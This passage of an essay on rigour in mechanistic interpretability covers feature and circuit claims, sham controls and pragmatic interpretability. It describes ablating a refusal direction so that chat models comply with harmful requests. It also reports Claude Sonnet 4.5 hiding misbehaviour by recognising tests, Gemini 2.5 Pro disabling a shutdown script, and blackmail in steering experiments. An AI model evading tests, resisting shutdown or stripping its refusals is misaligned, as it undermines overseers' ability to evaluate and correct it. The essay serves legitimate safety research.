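Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. A method that looks for neurons will return neurons, and its users can easily assume that the network is organised that way. Researchers can test this by looking one level up or down. Someone who finds a neuron for legal language can switch it off and see whether the rest of the layer still carries the information and the model still uses it. If the pattern spans a whole layer, they can check whether a few neurons would be enough.

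In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode details of a task from the rest of the population after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those details. In artificial networks, however, researchers have found single units with a clear meaning, and manipulating them changed the output as expected.

Hu and colleagues also suggest looking for what stays the same when other things change. In some language models, the algorithm that a circuit carries out has stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components performing it changed. Whether this counts as a successful replication depends on whether the researcher defined the original finding as an algorithm or as a list of attention heads. Researchers should state which definition they are using in the preregistered plan, so that they can't pick the more convenient one afterwards.

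The same approach could help resolve the neuron dispute. Each side would describe the same number of units (neurons, SAE latents or randomly rotated directions) and predict what changing them would do on new text. If the predictions based on neurons and latents were equally accurate, the experiment would give no reason to prefer either.

### Is it a problem to have several explanations?

Many scientists accept more than one explanation of the same thing. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum using forces or using energy (the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian methods), and they choose whichever makes the calculation easier. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that one could ask only whether an explanation helps people predict and control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But once researchers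 have fixed the purpose and the measure of error, which explanation does best is an objective question.

Large laboratories have been moving towards practical goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models completely to monitoring them and investigating misbehaviour. This includes work at several levels of abstraction.

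This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but an explanation that is useful for one purpose may not be useful for another. Suppose that the two components $a$ and $b$ both carry a signal that a model is about to do something dangerous. A company that only wants a warning can monitor either one, whether its engineers believe that the output copies $a$ or $b$. But if the company switches off $a$ to prevent the behaviour, the model will still produce it through $b$. Further training might also leave the signal only in $b$, and a monitor on $a$ would then fail without anyone noticing.

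*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting uncertainty about explanations, much as doctors report a confidence interval with a drug trial's result. For a circuit, researchers could list every explanation that passed the tests. If the company's engineers had listed "$a$", "$b$" and "either is enough", they would have known to switch off each component separately before relying on the result.

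## What a feature claim and a circuit claim each need

Claims about features and circuits combine several smaller claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the next.

### Eight steps and their likeliest errors

The claim that a latent represents legal language usually has four parts: the latent is active on certain inputs, "legal language" is the right label, the feature exists in the network and not only in the text, and the network uses it. The claim that a set of heads picks the indirect object also has four: the heads matter, they suffice for the task, each does its supposed job, and the account holds on new inputs. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a small open model.

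| Step | Likeliest error | Safeguard that would expose it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature: active on certain inputs | A theme in the few top passages, or in one dataset | Preregistered count on new text of several kinds | A day to write the plan, minutes of computing |
| Feature: the label is right | A neighbouring label fits the same passages | Blind judges choose among similar labels | Two hours per judge for 40 latents |
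| Feature: in the network, not only the text | Any network would pass on the same structure | The same search in networks with random weights | About 12 hours of processor time per SAE |
| Feature: the network uses it | The information is idle, or a patch opens a dormant pathway | Changing the direction and then the whole component, with random directions as a sham | Minutes to hours of computing |
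| Circuit: the parts matter | A backup hides a part's role, or a part matters no more than a random one | Removing parts in combination, with random parts as a sham | Hours of computing |
| Circuit: the parts suffice | The score depends on how researchers switch off the rest | Preregistered method, with random circuits of the same size as a sham | A day to write the plan, hours of computing |
| Circuit: each part does its job | A story that fits only the examples that suggested it | Predictions of each part's output on ordinary text, which a blind judge scores | Days or weeks of labour |
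| Circuit: holds on new inputs | An account of one sentence template | A sceptic chooses new templates, and the researcher registers predictions | Days or weeks of negotiation, minutes of computing |

Researchers can easily pass the first step and assume the second. In the 2023 online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cited a "French neuron" as a sign that networks have understandable structure. When a sceptic questioned this, Nanda agreed that his team had studied the neuron only on EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and had not tried hard to show that it is active only on French. The model also has several French neurons, and the sceptics thought they could not all be doing the same thing, so the label "French" probably leaves out much of what each one does. To test this, a researcher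 can use the label to predict the neuron's activation, subtract the prediction from the real value, and check whether the remainder still improves the network's performance.

### The refusal direction

Chat models refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues claimed that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream. They concentrated on the last of the four steps, whether the network uses the feature. Removing the direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

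In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with a strict limit on the chance of error. They set out to show that removing some direction would stop refusals on more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. In the five models that normally refuse most such requests, 120 to 200 queries were enough to show this. On a set of 572 harmful requests, removing the direction cut refusal rates from between 65 and 91 per cent to 1.4 per cent or less. Adding a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests.

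He and colleagues conclude that these queries certify that refusals "depend on one direction". This is a little too strong, because a misleading direction can pass the same test. In the tiny network that Makelov and colleagues built, the hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, and the misleading direction is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. Removing $v$ gives

$$(x, 0, x) - \left(\tfrac{x}{2}, \tfrac{x}{2}, 0\right) = \left(\tfrac{x}{2}, -\tfrac{x}{2}, x\right), \qquad y = -x + x = 0$$

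The output disappears, even though the network normally sends nothing through $v$. The refusal direction is probably not like this, because it is in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be less common. But the queries show only that removing the direction stops refusals.

The evidence for the label "refusal" is weaker. A direction that represented "this request is harmful" would produce the same results, because a model that classified every request as harmful would refuse them all. A researcher could test this by removing the direction and prompting the model to classify harmful requests. If it still classifies them as harmful but no longer refuses them, "refusal" is the better label.

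The first step is also somewhat doubtful when an SAE supplies the feature. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a refusal feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted text but that failed to carry over to web text in the same model. For the third step, a network with random weights would be a poor sham control because it cannot refuse anything. Removing random directions from the chat model would be more informative.

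### The circuit for "Mary and John"

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing the right name in GPT-2 small is probably the most thoroughly tested circuit claim.

**The parts matter.** Wang and colleagues showed that removing any head in the circuit changes the result by at least 1 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name, if a suitable set of other heads is removed first. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied a stricter test to the connections between components. They added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new connections at a time, and used the resulting changes as a sham control for removing the circuit's own connections. Some of the circuit's own connections mattered too little to pass. The two results are compatible because a head can matter even if some of its connections do not.

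**The parts suffice.** Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the circuit with averages from sentences about three unrelated people, and 87 per cent of the preference remained. But a smaller circuit they had built as a naive baseline came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46, so this score can't be used to tell which circuit is better. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the two differed by 3.09, almost as much as the model's whole preference of 3.56.

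The 87 per cent also depends on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied whether they switched off whole heads or single connections, which values they substituted, and at which tokens. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The order of averaging and dividing also mattered. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives $4/4.1$, or 98 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 538 per cent.

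Shi and colleagues also tested whether the circuit and the model each outperform the other on about half the sentences, and whether removing the circuit removes everything relevant to the task. The circuit failed both tests but was still far better than a random part of the network.

**A circuit claim needs evidence that each part does its job.** There is good evidence that the name movers copy names, but for the heads that detect repeated names, Wang and colleagues list several checks that they "omitted due to time constraints". They also found a head, 10.7, that makes the right answer less likely, and speculated that it helps the model hedge. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing later studied this head on ordinary text and concluded that it suppresses words the model is about to copy from earlier in the passage. Wang and colleagues had seen one instance of this more general behaviour. In the 2023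 dialogue, Nanda said that it explains 77 per cent of the head's contribution, or 30 to 40 per cent under a more specific version of the explanation.

**The account holds on new inputs.** If the circuit works by removing repeated names, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. As a control, they repeated the other name instead, and the error rate was 0.4 per cent. This was a good test because the prediction could have failed, but they ran it only on the full model.

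In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on such sentences too. The table shows the average preference for the right name.

| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit does better than the model on exactly the sentences where it should fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. Once researchers switch off everything outside the circuit, the heads that detect repeats receive input only from the second "John", so they can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. As a result, the circuit always avoids "John". The test gives away the answer, as thin cards did in the early psi experiments.

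Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these sentences and found all the same heads and most of the same connections. They see this as a sign that the circuit generalises well. The overlap supports the claim that these heads are involved, but not the claim that the heads carry out Wang and colleagues' three-step procedure.

Other researchers have found differences that the original account leaves out. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used SAEs and largely confirmed the original heads, but found that the circuit differs slightly depending on which name comes first. He and colleagues found that replacing three heads' output at the last token is enough to switch GPT-2 small's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. In five models with the same architecture but different random seeds, two heads were enough.

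### What the checks cost

He and colleagues derived a lower limit on the number of experiments it takes to establish a claim:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, and $D$ is the average information that one experiment provides against the nearest possibility that would make the claim false. Suppose the claim is that patching some set of heads switches the answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and the true rate is $p$. Then

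$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{0.9} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a test needs at least 180 experiments on average if the true rate is 95 per cent, and about 5,200 if it is 91 per cent. The actual tests used between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum number of experiments.

They then registered 223 claims about circuits in seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted how many interventions each claim would need. They established 220 of the claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions, and 89 per cent of the counts fell within the predicted range. If an intervention takes a tenth of a second, 45,000 take 75 minutes. Showing that no smaller circuit would do takes more interventions. Ruling out every pair of heads took 100,000 to 300,000, or up to about eight hours at the same speed.

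The usual shortcut is to measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it clears the threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method still accepted the claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

Computing time is therefore a minor obstacle for circuit claims in models of this size, but a larger one for SAEs. A single significance test needs SAEs for 20 random networks. At 12 hours each, these would take ten days on one processor, and an SAE with millions of latents would take far longer. A laboratory could run the sham on a smaller SAE and use the result as a rough guide.

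Labour is usually the larger cost. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) cite a DeepMind study in which researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, responsible for one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as a reason to invest less in the field, but it is also a reason to try a second format early, which would take a few days at most.

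### Would strict standards stifle the field?

Many interpretability findings began with someone exploring a model's internals. When Nanda's team posted about its change of direction, one commenter argued that asking researchers to justify projects by their expected payoff steers them away from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. Demands for rigour could do similar harm. Wang and colleagues published before they had finished their checks, which let other people find the problems sooner.

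The case for free exploration is strong, but it only justifies delaying the safeguards. A researcher can look at anything in any order if she then claims only the steps she has tested. She needs random networks as a comparison if she writes that the model has learned the concept of law, but not if she writes only that a latent was active on the legal passages in her sample.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a project that worked this way. A team supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. It eventually noticed that the main direction of variation in the activations seemed to track this character. The team only then asked whether holding the model at the Assistant end of this direction makes it harder to manipulate, which is a question with a clear answer. Nanda and colleagues think the project might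 have been unproductive if the team had started with such a test.

The objection is most convincing against journals or funders that would require all eight steps from every paper. Such a rule would favour rich laboratories and push everyone else towards tiny networks, where the checks are easy.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Nanda and his team propose a different standard, which judges an explanation by whether it helps with a chosen task. Researchers should pick a real goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. The team also wants them to try simple methods before complicated ones. Those who prefer to explore should set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they found.

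The team reached this view partly through their work on SAEs. In the first half of 2024 they mainly tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations better, but Nanda says in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little from this. They learned more once they tried to use the SAEs. They had expected classifiers built on latents to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. SAEs helped researchers find hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

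When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests had dropped to zero because it had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team computed a vector by taking the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple vector.

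In a third case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of math problems. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

A test like this catches explanations that add nothing to what a simpler method achieves. The baseline works somewhat like a sham control, because it shows how much of the success was possible without the explanation. When run on fresh data, the test also catches patterns that arose by chance. Researchers would have seen the weaknesses of SAEs sooner with this test than they did with reconstruction scores.

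It is weaker at catching a wrong explanation of a real success. Gemini's compliance is consistent with confusion, but also with a model that resists shutdown unless someone explicitly forbids it. The vector might have increased Claude's misbehaviour by disrupting the model in some other way. Nanda and colleagues call it a core difficulty to verify that a change in behaviour comes from the model's awareness of being tested. They also mention that several vectors stopped the model from talking about tests without making it resort to blackmail, so Lindsey's team had to explore further. Somebody who tries many vectors and keeps the one that produces the most misbehaviour may be selecting for side effects. Random vectors of the same size would be a suitable sham control, and testing the chosen vector in new scenarios would show whether its effect was due to chance.

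The task can also be a poor stand-in for the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises measuring progress by any chosen downstream metric. That seems too sweeping, because researchers can choose a task that tests understanding, such as finding a hidden objective without being told what it is.

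### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues want people to use interpretability to evaluate models, and argue that its claims must first meet three criteria. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs give the same mechanism and small changes to the input do not alter it. It is predictive if it specifies what should happen in conditions that nobody has tried. They rate four families of methods:

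| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck is a network that experts train to recognise named concepts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and to base its answer on them. An attention map shows which words an attention head draws on. The comparison leaves out activation patching, though Lee and colleagues discuss interventions in the text.

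They use a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors to show why reproducibility is not enough. A neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine could represent "doctor" or "male". Both labels fit every training sentence, so repeating the analysis cannot show which is right. The labels imply different behavior on a sentence about a male nurse, so the third criterion can separate them. The high mark for probes has the same weakness, because a probe can reliably read information that the network never uses.

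Lin and Liu examined ten papers closely and found partial falsifiability tests in three and none in the other seven. They put Wang and colleagues' paper among the seven, although the test on sentences with two repeated names could have refuted its account. Lin and Liu were probably looking for tests of the assumptions behind a causal claim, which are rarer than tests of its predictions.

Rating whole methods can also mislead, because errors occur in particular claims. A preregistered test of one latent on new kinds of text is falsifiable, even if most work with SAEs is not. A claim can also meet all three criteria without describing anything the network learned. One example is a correct description of a latent that activates on a single word in a network with random weights.
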